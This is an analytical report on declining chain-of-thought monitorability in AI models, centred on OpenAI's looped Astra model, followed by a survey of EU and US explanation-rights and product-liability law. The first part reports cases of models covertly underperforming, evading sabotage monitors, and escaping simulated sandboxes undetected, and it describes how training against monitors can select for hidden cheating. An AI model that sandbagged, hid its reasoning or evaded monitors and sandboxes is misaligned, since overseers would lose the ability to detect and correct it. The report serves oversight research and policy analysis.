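In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere warned that developers could lose the ability to read their models' reasoning. They described several ways ordinary training might cause this. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning and less on human writing, a model's text may drift away from language people can follow. Grading the chain of thought directly may make it a less faithful record of the model's reasoning, though it may also teach the model to reason more safely. Grading only the answers can also change the reasoning by accident, because many of the same weights produce both.

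Using a monitor during training can also make it less effective. When the monitor catches a model cheating on a training task, the developer repairs the task and trains again. Over many rounds, this may favour models whose cheating does not show in their text, because developers repair only the tasks where they detect cheating.

This can all happen without any developer wanting opacity. But the warning makes it hard for developers to claim ignorance, especially OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models were.

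### How recurrent depth works

In an ordinary transformer, the calculation behind each word passes through every layer once. Recurrent depth, also called looping, sends it through some of the layers several times before the model writes the next word. Take an invented model with 60 layers that runs its middle 20 layers four times:

1. The text so far enters as lists of numbers, and the first 20 layers process it.
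2. The middle 20 layers process the result.
3. The output of the middle block returns to the start of that block, and the same layers process it again with the same weights. The model repeats this until the block has run four times.
4. The last 20 layers turn the result into a probability for every possible next word.

The number of layers of computation before the next word is

layers that run once + number of runs × layers in the block,

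which here is 40 + 4 × 20 = 120. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, call this the effective depth.

The important quantity for oversight is opaque serial depth, the longest sequence of steps, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out without passing through human-readable text. If each layer counts as one step, looping doubles this depth from 60 to 120. The model can still write a chain of thought and read it back, but it can do twice as much computation between one word and the next.

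Other designs would increase opaque serial depth much more. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka describes one from August 2026 that feeds the model's final internal state for one word directly into the calculation for the next. A sequence of unwritten steps can then continue for as long as the model keeps writing.

| Invented model | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ordinary layers | 60 | 60 |
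| 60 layers, with 20 of them run four times | 40 + 4 × 20 | 120 |
| 60 layers, with the final state passed on through 1,000 words | 60 × 1,000 | 60,000 |

Looping appeals to developers because it gives a model more computation without more weights to store. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones using 50% to 90% less computing power. But running a block a second time takes about as much computation as running a new one, as Raschka explains, so the savings depend heavily on what researchers compare. He reports a September 2026 study that gave looped and ordinary models about the same number of weights, the same computation per word and the same memory for earlier text. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less computation in training to predict text equally well. This comparison better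 shows what a developer gives up by not looping. On a training run that cost $1bn, looping would save $68m to $180m.

### The dispute over Astra

Two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth to improve the model, and that the technique would make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026) reports in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

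Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not.

This fear does not depend on anyone preferring opacity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that looping saves a developer $100m and that the loss of readability causes an expected $300m of harm, of which the developer would have to pay $60m. Every developer in that position gains $40m by looping and leaves society $200m worse off. A developer that refuses to loop has to compete with rivals whose costs are lower. The harm from a small amount of looping could be close to zero, but the developer pays for only part of whatever harm it causes, which is also what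 makes ignorance profitable in the economic models of liability.

Kahn mentions that obscuring part of the reasoning can also help the developer by making a model harder to distill. Someone who extracts the chain of thought to copy the model gets only what it wrote, and the repeated passes through the block produce no text. The benefit is probably small for OpenAI, which already hid its models' reasoning from customers, and nothing in the reporting suggests that it was the reason for the design.

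Pachocki replied on X that OpenAI cared deeply about chain-of-thought monitoring and wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Pachocki gave one figure as evidence, that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He conceded that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture.

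Hashim takes the figure as a sign that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, because GPT-4, released in 2023, could not do much in a single step. The figure rules out the most alarming designs, in which unwritten reasoning continues over thousands of words. But depth limits only the number of steps, and a well-trained model may still achieve a lot with them. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra solved hard mathematics problems with no written working. Outsiders also cannot check the figure, since OpenAI has not published the depth of either model.

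Raschka notes that a looped model can still write a chain of thought, and Astra does. Some of the reporting overstated how opaque looping makes a model. Kahn, for example, writes that the final answer is a looped model's only readable output.

### What OpenAI measured

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper from October 2025, distinguishes the legibility of a chain of thought, meaning whether a person can read and follow it, from its coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed. The paper treats both as early warning signs, but not as proof that the text is faithful to what the model computed.

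Before Astra, OpenAI's measurements had been fairly encouraging. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that reading their reasoning could be far more effective than watching only their actions and answers. In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about what to put in their chains of thought. OpenAI wants this ability, which it calls controllability, to be low, because a model that cannot control its reasoning text probably cannot hide things in it either. The models did badly on the test, and OpenAI described the result as good news.

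Astra did much better. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong commentary that quotes the model's system card at length, gives the results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long.

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instructions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. According to the system card, OpenAI would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform covertly.

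OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. People can still read what Astra writes, but it writes down less of its reasoning. Tasks that are too long for the model to do without writing therefore remain comparatively safe. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that when OpenAI gave the model secret mathematical side tasks that required written working, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected them every time. The commentary objects that OpenAI is too optimistic about which tasks are safe. A model can write useful but innocent-looking notes during a harmful task, so it may be able to do more tasks undetected than it can do without writing.

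Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to misbehave. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI thinks Astra behaves better, which could explain the difference. But some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading its chain of thought, which has become a less reliable source. The apparent improvement in behaviour is therefore harder to separate from this loss of reliability than OpenAI implies in its summary.

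### Whether the architecture is to blame

OpenAI attributes the decline to a jump in Astra's intelligence. Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 warning, had joined the company by the time Astra appeared. He wrote that this jump caused the decline, not the model's architecture or training aimed at the chain of thought. A more capable model can complete steps internally that a weaker model has to write out.

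OpenAI's November 2026 study, co-authored by Pachocki, examined two proxies for monitorability: how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how well they control the chain of thought when they write one. Models reason better without a chain of thought as the base model's perplexity falls, meaning that it predicts text better. Lowering perplexity is much of what developers mean by building a better base model. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this relationship in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. If it holds, a developer cannot improve its base models in the usual way without also making their reasoning somewhat harder to monitor.

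The study is only loosely consistent with OpenAI's position in September. It found that some architectural changes also improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Pachocki had said that the downward trend did not depend on architecture, which could still be true if architecture only adds to the trend. The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability, whereas OpenAI had found in March that controllability fell quickly with more training of this kind. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability cannot be the whole explanation, citing this reversal and Astra's large deviation from the earlier trend. It adds that the decline was largest in tests where a model would have something to hide.

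Raschka sides with OpenAI on looping. He argues that a better model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes, and says nobody complained that GPT-5.6 Sol was much less interpretable than the smaller Luna, which uses 80% more tokens for similar results. But OpenAI's December 2025 results showed that a smaller model that thinks for longer is easier to monitor than a larger one of similar ability, so the switch from Luna to Sol may have made monitoring harder without many people noticing.

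The most direct evidence on looping comes from Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, who tested Ouro, a family of small looped models from ByteDance whose number of loops a researcher can change. They gave the models questions together with a hint, such as a user's correct guess, and had another model check whether the chain of thought admitted to using it. The score has to allow for questions that the model would have got right anyway. The share of right answers that the hint must have caused is at least

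(success rate with the hint − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the hint,

and the monitorability score is the share of right answers that the monitor flags, divided by this figure and capped at 1. Suppose a model gets 80% right with the hint and 40% without it. At least half of its right answers then depend on the hint, and a monitor that flags 30% of them scores 0.6. A monitor that flagged everything would score 1, so the measure does not penalise false alarms.

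When the researchers told the smaller Ouro model not to mention the hint and raised the number of loops from four to eight, its scores fell on three kinds of question.

| Questions | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The scores hardly changed on the other five kinds of question. The declines do not seem to come from the model getting worse at the questions or writing shorter chains of thought. But when Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, they found no sign that the looped ones were generally harder to monitor. This comparison is noisier because the models also differ in their training.

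These results make it plausible that a small amount of looping made Astra only slightly harder to monitor and that a large amount would do more harm. But Astra is vastly larger than Ouro, so the results don't settle the question. OpenAI says the effect was minor, which the public currently can't check. OpenAI could come much closer to an answer by training two models that differ only in whether they have loops and publishing how well monitors read each one.

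### What AISI found

AISI tests models before release and does not sell any, so its results are useful for checking a developer's own account. In May 2026 it predicted that oversight would become harder. Taylor and colleagues found that by December some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than expected.

The most striking result was Astra's success on 40-minute mathematics problems without written working. In September, AISI had estimated about 30 minutes for the system card. It warned that it had limited time and that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. But the increase from six minutes for earlier models is so large that the trend would look harmless only if contamination explained most of it.

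凤凰网 also reports that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. In another test reported by 凤凰网, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT, whose developer it did not name, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts.

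The 45% covers only the runs in which the model tried to escape. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and the model still refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

The sandbox results bear on developers' incentives because they show what a developer loses when it can no longer rely on reasoning text. Monitors that see only actions are the obvious replacement, but they are getting less reliable in at least some settings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. A developer that gave up readable reasoning would therefore lose a monitoring tool it still needs.

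### Who pays for monitoring

OpenAI monitors all the work Astra does with tools for outside customers. Inside the company, it monitors everything Astra and similar models do, including their chains of thought. It also requires an alignment evaluation before staff can start using such a model. Because agents produce far more text than people could read, another model has to read most of it.

OpenAI has not published its monitoring costs, but a rough calculation shows why they could be large. If a customer's task produces 50,000 tokens of reasoning and actions at $10 per million tokens, and a cheaper model reads them all at $1 per million, the task costs 50 cents and the monitoring 5 cents. At 100 million tasks a month, the developer spends $5m a month on monitoring that its customers never see. A stronger monitor would cost more, and a developer under price pressure could easily be tempted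 to check only a sample.

The spending is some of the best evidence against the idea that OpenAI generally prefers opacity. Monitoring creates records that a claimant could use in court, and a company that valued deniability would avoid creating them. OpenAI also helped outsiders measure the problem by releasing most of its monitorability tests, with code for scoring them, in April 2026 (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). It has also disclosed that it accidentally graded chains of thought while training several earlier models, including GPT-5.4 mini, despite its policy against this. It found no clear damage but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

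Some of this conduct has less flattering explanations. OpenAI expanded its monitoring weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, when regulators and customers were watching it closely. A company that pays to read its model's reasoning may also want to keep that reasoning from everyone else, and OpenAI keeps control of the evidence. For example, it does not offer the public a version of Astra that answers without reasoning, which it says is not useful enough, so outside researchers cannot repeat some of the most important measurements.

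Monitoring also has commercial uses. OpenAI says that reading chains of thought has helped it develop its models, and it has caught misbehaviour during training this way. A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks wastes an expensive training run and disappoints customers, so a developer has reason to look for cheating even if no law requires it. Businesses that give agents access to their files and accounts also benefit from a monitor that stops harmful actions, but while the reasoning stays hidden, they have to trust the developer's description of how well the monitor works.

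Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's preferences are harder to determine. Researchers from both companies put their names to the 2025 warning, but that takes less effort than running monitors. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that earlier Claude models had much more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models did, possibly because Anthropic had accidentally trained on the text. Astra now has a similar degree of control. So the developer best known for interpretability research did not necessarily have the most readable chains of thought, and there is no known evidence that anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI wanted their models to have this control.

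### Reading internal states instead

If models write less of their reasoning, developers could try to read it from the numbers inside the model. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns which patterns in a model's internal states accompany something of interest, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. A probe reuses calculations the model has already made, so it needs very little extra computation. More ambitious methods try to identify which concepts a model is using or to translate its internal states into sentences. These methods take expert time, and the translations may be wrong.

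| | Reading the chain of thought | Reading internal states |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A model that writes its reasoning down | Access to the model's internals and a way to decode them |
| Main cost | A second model that reads all the text | Very little for a probe, a lot for an expert investigation |
| What it can miss | Reasoning that the model did not write | Anything that researchers did not look for or misread |
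| Main commercial use | Catching cheating in training and agents' mistakes | Cheap filters against misuse |

Companies differ more in their use of interpretability than in their use of chain-of-thought monitoring. Anthropic has used interpretability in pre-release safety tests since at least 2025. That year, its researchers looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs that the model recognised tests, then checked whether it behaved worse when they suppressed those signs. Google DeepMind has reported using probes to detect misuse in the public versions of Gemini. OpenAI relies mostly on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* says OpenAI uses no other technique for looking inside its models, and the system card lists monitoring internal states among the alternatives OpenAI is still investigating.

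This makes OpenAI the developer with the most to lose from unreadable reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay that OpenAI published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) calls for stronger safeguards as models become more capable. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes his statement in the essay that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". It is hard to see why a company would deliberately weaken the method its own case for safety depends on before it had a replacement.

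Better interpretability could also help developers understand their models while giving them less incentive to keep those models readable to everyone else. A company that could read internal states well would need the chain of thought less, and would find it easier to adopt a cheaper design that writes less. It could then monitor its model without producing text that a rival might copy or that a judge could understand without an expert.

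For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, charities and universities about five sources of information on what a model is doing, including its behaviour, its chain of thought and its internal states. The report concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes, so a developer that lets the chain of thought deteriorate cannot yet count on internal states to make up for it.

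### Deliberate opacity, accepted opacity or neither

Whether OpenAI had a readable alternative depends on what made Astra less readable. Leaving out the loops would have raised the cost of training by roughly 7% to 22%, if the September study of looping is a fair guide. That is substantial but affordable for a company of OpenAI's size. According to OpenAI, however, it would have done very little to make Astra more readable. OpenAI could also have offered a smaller model that thinks for longer. Its December 2025 study found that such a model can match a larger one's performance and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computation for every answer. This works only for tasks that the smaller model can do at all, so it could not replace Astra on the hardest tasks Astra can do.

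Training a model to be more monitorable may be the better remedy. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra training stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. But they published the method after Astra's release, and nobody has shown that it works on a model of Astra's size.

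OpenAI knew about the problem before it released Astra. Pachocki had co-written the warning, and the company had itself measured the trade-off between model size and readability and had the results of Astra's tests. If anything counts against OpenAI, it is the decision to release the model despite knowing this.

It is much less clear that OpenAI gained from the opacity itself. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports the company's position that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models but that nobody intended this. Such a denial is weak evidence by itself, but OpenAI's spending supports it. The company already pays heavily for an incomplete account of Astra's reasoning, so it would almost certainly accept a free and complete one for its own use. It would refuse to give that account to its customers and competitors.

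OpenAI's opacity towards its users is deliberate, as it has been since 2024. The model's reasoning has also become harder for OpenAI itself to read. The part of this loss that comes from the loops and the choice of a larger model looks like accepted opacity, because the company knew that both could make monitoring harder and wanted their benefits. The part that comes from better prediction of text may be unavoidable with the methods that existed in September 2026, unless not building or not releasing the model counts as an alternative. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how large each part is.

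The classification could change quickly. If Bakker and Anwar's training works on large models at a modest cost, a developer that declines to use it will need a better reason than OpenAI had for Astra. Cost would be a believable reason at first, but less so if the developer were also arguing in court that nobody could have known its model's reasoning.

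## Laws that make unexplained decisions costly

When a company says nobody can explain its model, the person the model turned down usually bears the consequences. Legislators can shift some of those consequences to the company by requiring it to give reasons for its decisions, or by making it easier for people to win damages when the company cannot show how its product worked. European and American law now does some of both, but several of the rules are very new and one has lost much of its official backing.

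### A credit score and a €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court as CK. An automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also showed her a score that suggested her credit was very good, and claimed that anything further was a trade secret.

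The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German company SCHUFA, EU judges ruled that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if the business receiving the score relies heavily on it. The right can therefore apply even when a company, like Dun & Bradstreet, only supplies the score.

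In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must explain to CK, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, and the company cannot refuse to explain because the calculation is complex. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. If the Austrian court confirms that the score she saw differed from the one used to deny her the contract, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain the difference.

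The judges also held that EU law does not permit Austria's blanket exception for trade secrets, which had generally let companies refuse an explanation that would reveal one. A company that wants to withhold something must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Honest companies lose little by this, since their competitors still see nothing, but a company that claims a trade secret to hide careless work now has to show that work to an official.

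The case is less encouraging about what explanation rights achieve in practice. An Austrian court had already found Dun & Bradstreet in breach in October 2019, and that decision became final. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce it, although the company had given CK no further information. The EU ruling came more than five years after the Austrian decision and sent the case back to Vienna. Few people would fight that long over a phone contract, so companies may still lose little by refusing to explain.

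CK would also find it hard to check any explanation she eventually receives. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she would need the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To check their accuracy, she would also need a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The EU judges did not give her a right to all of this. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts more disputes about when and how companies must consult the authorities, and more work for those authorities. Cofone and Strandburg cite research by Wulf and Seizov that found explanations under the GDPR were often vague, incomplete or impossible to act on. That research appeared in 2024, before the ruling, so it cannot show whether the ruling has improved explanations.

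### Article 86 of the AI Act

A bank could try to avoid the GDPR right by having an employee approve each of its model's recommendations, since the decisions would then no longer be fully automated. The EU's AI Act removes much of this advantage. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, lets people demand an explanation of a decision that a deployer made "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a person had the final say. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so it cannot simply point to the employee who signed.

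The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that the affected person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* notes that the high-risk list includes credit scoring but excepts systems that detect financial fraud, where the case for secrecy is strongest. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that the right may have limited practical impact alongside its GDPR equivalent.

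Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In July the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed the main requirements for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only the part of the Act that classifies high-risk systems and sets duties for their developers and deployers. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendments did not change the general starting date of 2 August.

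Even so, the right may have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are among those postponed. The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules start, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. This group includes every high-risk system in use today. Read literally, the exemption extends to Article 86, so a private bank could refuse to explain a decision by its existing scoring tool. A court might read the exemption more narrowly. In the meantime, vendors have a reason to sell a system before the deadline and then avoid significant changes to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

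### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must usually notify the applicant within 30 days and either state the specific main reasons or offer to state them on request. It cannot just say that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender that cannot find out why its model refused someone therefore cannot comply, which makes an unreadable model less attractive to buy.

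In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rules for many lenders, published a circular stating that a model's complexity did not excuse a lender from giving applicants specific reasons. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act and Regulation B did not change, so lenders still owe applicants those reasons. But a lender that uses an opaque model and sends vague notices now has less reason to expect the Bureau to act against it.

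Private lawsuits put only modest pressure on lenders. A court can award one applicant up to $10,000 in punitive damages, on top of compensation for actual losses and legal costs. In a class action, the limit on punitive damages is $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower. For a lender that sends a million faulty notices, that limit works out to at most 50 cents a notice.

Even a lender that follows the rules can choose what an applicant learns. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender can identify the main reasons for a denial by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with either the average among applicants who only just passed or the average among all applicants. The figures below are invented and use a pass mark of 100.

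| Factor | This applicant | Applicants who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| Time at current address | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Neighbourhood | 15 | 35 | 27 |
| Total | 65 | 100 | 100 |

The applicant lost the most points on neighbourhood (20) when compared with those who just passed, but on income (15) when compared with everyone. A lender that would rather not discuss neighbourhoods, which can stand in for race, could choose the second method and list income first. Under the commentary, the lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The applicant may therefore read "income" without learning how much more she would have needed, which the EU judges suggested telling people.

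The duty has probably influenced what vendors sell. American credit scores come with reason codes, short labels for the factors that lowered the score, which lenders use in their notices. However, lenders might want reason codes even if the law didn't require notices, since the codes help staff answer customers' questions.

### Who has to prove the defect

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage that their defective products cause, whether or not they were careless, and it expressly covers software. It also changes who has to find the evidence when a product injures someone. According to the law firm CMS, many respondents to the consultation that preceded the directive saw the burden of proof as an obstacle. The directive targets the gain a manufacturer makes when a victim cannot work out what went wrong.

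A case against the maker of a medical AI system, for example, could proceed as follows:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. At the patient's request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can require an understandable presentation and can protect trade secrets.
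3. If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the manufacturer does disclose it but the system is so complex that the patient still faces excessive difficulty, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the patient shows that what is presumed is likely.
5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

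The fourth step matters most for neural networks, where access to documents may not be enough. Fernández Llorca and colleagues quote an EU expert group's view that tracing how an AI system's inputs led to its output may be "difficult, very time-consuming and expensive". Until now, that expense has mostly protected the manufacturer. Under the directive, the manufacturer may have to bear it to rebut a presumption, and would spend less defending a system whose reasoning is readable.

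Ignorance is also a weaker defence here than under the "actual information" version of negligence. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is objective, so a company gains nothing by not looking. As methods for reading models improve, fewer defects will qualify for this defence. For the largest language models, though, a manufacturer may still be able to argue truthfully that nobody knew how to find the defect.

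The disclosure duty covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so a developer that kept no record of its model's reasoning has nothing to hand over. A court could hardly presume a defect because the developer withheld text that no longer exists, and the patient would have to rely on the fourth step. The AI Act will eventually help, because it requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and the directive lets a court presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. But the logging duty is among the requirements postponed to December 2027 or later.

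According to EU Monitor, member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. After a correction published in May 2026, the directive covers only products that reach the market after 8 December, so its effects can't be observed yet, and many systems already on sale will stay under the old rules.

The directive also does not cover most of the decisions that explanation rights are about. Victims can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data that they do not use for work. A patient harmed by an early discharge might qualify, but someone who was only refused a loan would not. Under this directive, therefore, the presumption that made opacity unprofitable in the bank example does not apply to a European bank's lending decisions.

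The proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered some of these claims by setting common EU rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims over damage caused by AI. Under the European Commission's 2022 proposal, a court could have ordered a defendant to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, if the defendant refused, presumed that it had breached its duty of care. A rejected loan applicant could have used these rules wherever national law provides compensation for discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Such applicants now depend on national rules of evidence, which differ between countries.

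### What a court can see and a competitor cannot

To avoid exposing a tool to copying or gaming, Cofone and Strandburg propose releasing information about it in stages, starting with its error profile. For a bank's lending model, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the bank discloses | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Approval rates and error rates for each group, and how the bank estimated them | The public |
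| Second | Where the training data came from, whom it represents and what the model is meant to predict | The public, apart from details people could game |
| Third | Code, the weight of each factor and full test results | An independent auditor or an expert agency |
| In a lawsuit | Whatever the claim requires | The claimant's lawyers and experts under a protective order, or the judge alone |

The bank would move to a later stage if an earlier one revealed a problem it could not justify.

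Cofone and Strandburg also anticipate the objection that nobody knows the error rates, since a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. They would accept estimates made with the best available methods. Approval rates by group require no estimate, and a marked difference between groups could by itself create a presumption that the bank must explain more. If the bank says it has no error profile because the developer never calculated one, regulators could ban the tool until the developer supplies it, so strategic ignorance would leave the bank unable to use the tool.

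European institutions already have some of the necessary powers. In disputes over stolen trade secrets, EU courts can restrict a document to a few people, who must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. They can also publish the judgment with the secret passages removed. The July amendments to the AI Act let the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order companies under its supervision to give access to their systems, explain them and retain relevant data. The office can appoint outside auditors to help. A company that withholds requested information or resists an inspection faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5bn, the maximum would be €5m a day, compared with $1,500 a day under New York's hiring law.

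Confidential inspection also has weaknesses. An auditor paid by the bank has a reason to be lenient, and an agency may employ experts on lending and experts on machine learning but nobody who understands both. Cofone and Strandburg call for attention to who funds auditors and suggest that representatives of affected groups should perhaps owe those groups a legal duty of loyalty. The public also has to trust conclusions it cannot check, which is one reason to keep the first stage public even when an auditor has seen everything else.

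### Protecting companies that test themselves

Disclosure duties may discourage companies from testing their models, and the Product Liability Directive's article on disclosure has no exemption for a company's own tests. The directive partly offsets this by considering what could objectively have been discovered, rather than what the company knew.

American credit law gives lenders a more direct reason to test. Under Regulation B, a lender can keep the results of a self-test from regulators and from applicants who sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The test must be designed to check compliance and must produce information the lender couldn't get from its existing records. Sending out pairs of testers who differ only in race therefore qualifies, but a statistical analysis of past loans doesn't, because it relies on those records. Feeding a scoring model invented applications that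 differ only in the applicant's sex might also qualify, though that is less certain.

If the test shows that a violation probably occurred, the lender must take appropriate corrective action or lose the protection, a condition that ordinary lawyer-client privilege doesn't have. The lender also loses the protection if it cites the results in its own defence.

Still, the results can remain hidden from the applicants whom the model treated unfairly before the repair. If asked, the lender has to reveal that it ran a test and what method it used, but applicants who don't suspect unfair treatment will not ask. Legislators could keep the detailed report confidential while requiring lenders to publish error rates for each group. Some lenders would then test less, for the same reason that some New York employers withheld their audits. To prevent this, the rule would have to make lenders lose more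 by publishing nothing than by publishing a bad result.

### Misleading explanations and small firms

A duty to explain can produce explanations, like the one CK received, that satisfy the rule but misinform the reader. The danger grows when a company uses a second, simpler model to explain a complicated one. Rudin has pointed out that an explanation that is correct 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader cannot tell which case applies. A language model can write fluent reasons for a decision whether or not those reasons played any part in it.

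The ruling's words "actually applied" rule out an invented explanation, but someone has to detect one. An authority with access to the model could do so without understanding its internals. If the bank says that another €300 of monthly income would have changed the result, the authority can change the income and run the model again. This test would not expose every misleading explanation. The bank might truthfully mention income but omit that a different neighbourhood would also have led to approval. The authority could test that too, but an applicant with only the bank's letter could run neither test.

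Compliance costs burden small firms most because much of the work costs the same whatever a firm's size. If an error profile costs €200,000 to produce, a lender with a million applications pays 20 cents for each, while one with 10,000 pays €20. Cofone and Strandburg would reduce this difference by making developers calculate error profiles, since developers choose the training data and test the model anyway. One calculation could then serve many lenders, but this would not help small developers, and a lender whose customers differ from those in the developer's data would still need its own profile.

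EU law makes some allowances for smaller firms and non-commercial developers. When a larger manufacturer builds a small company's software into a product, the two can agree that the manufacturer will not reclaim from the software company any compensation it pays to victims. The Product Liability Directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and the amended AI Act lowers the maximum fines for some medium-sized firms.

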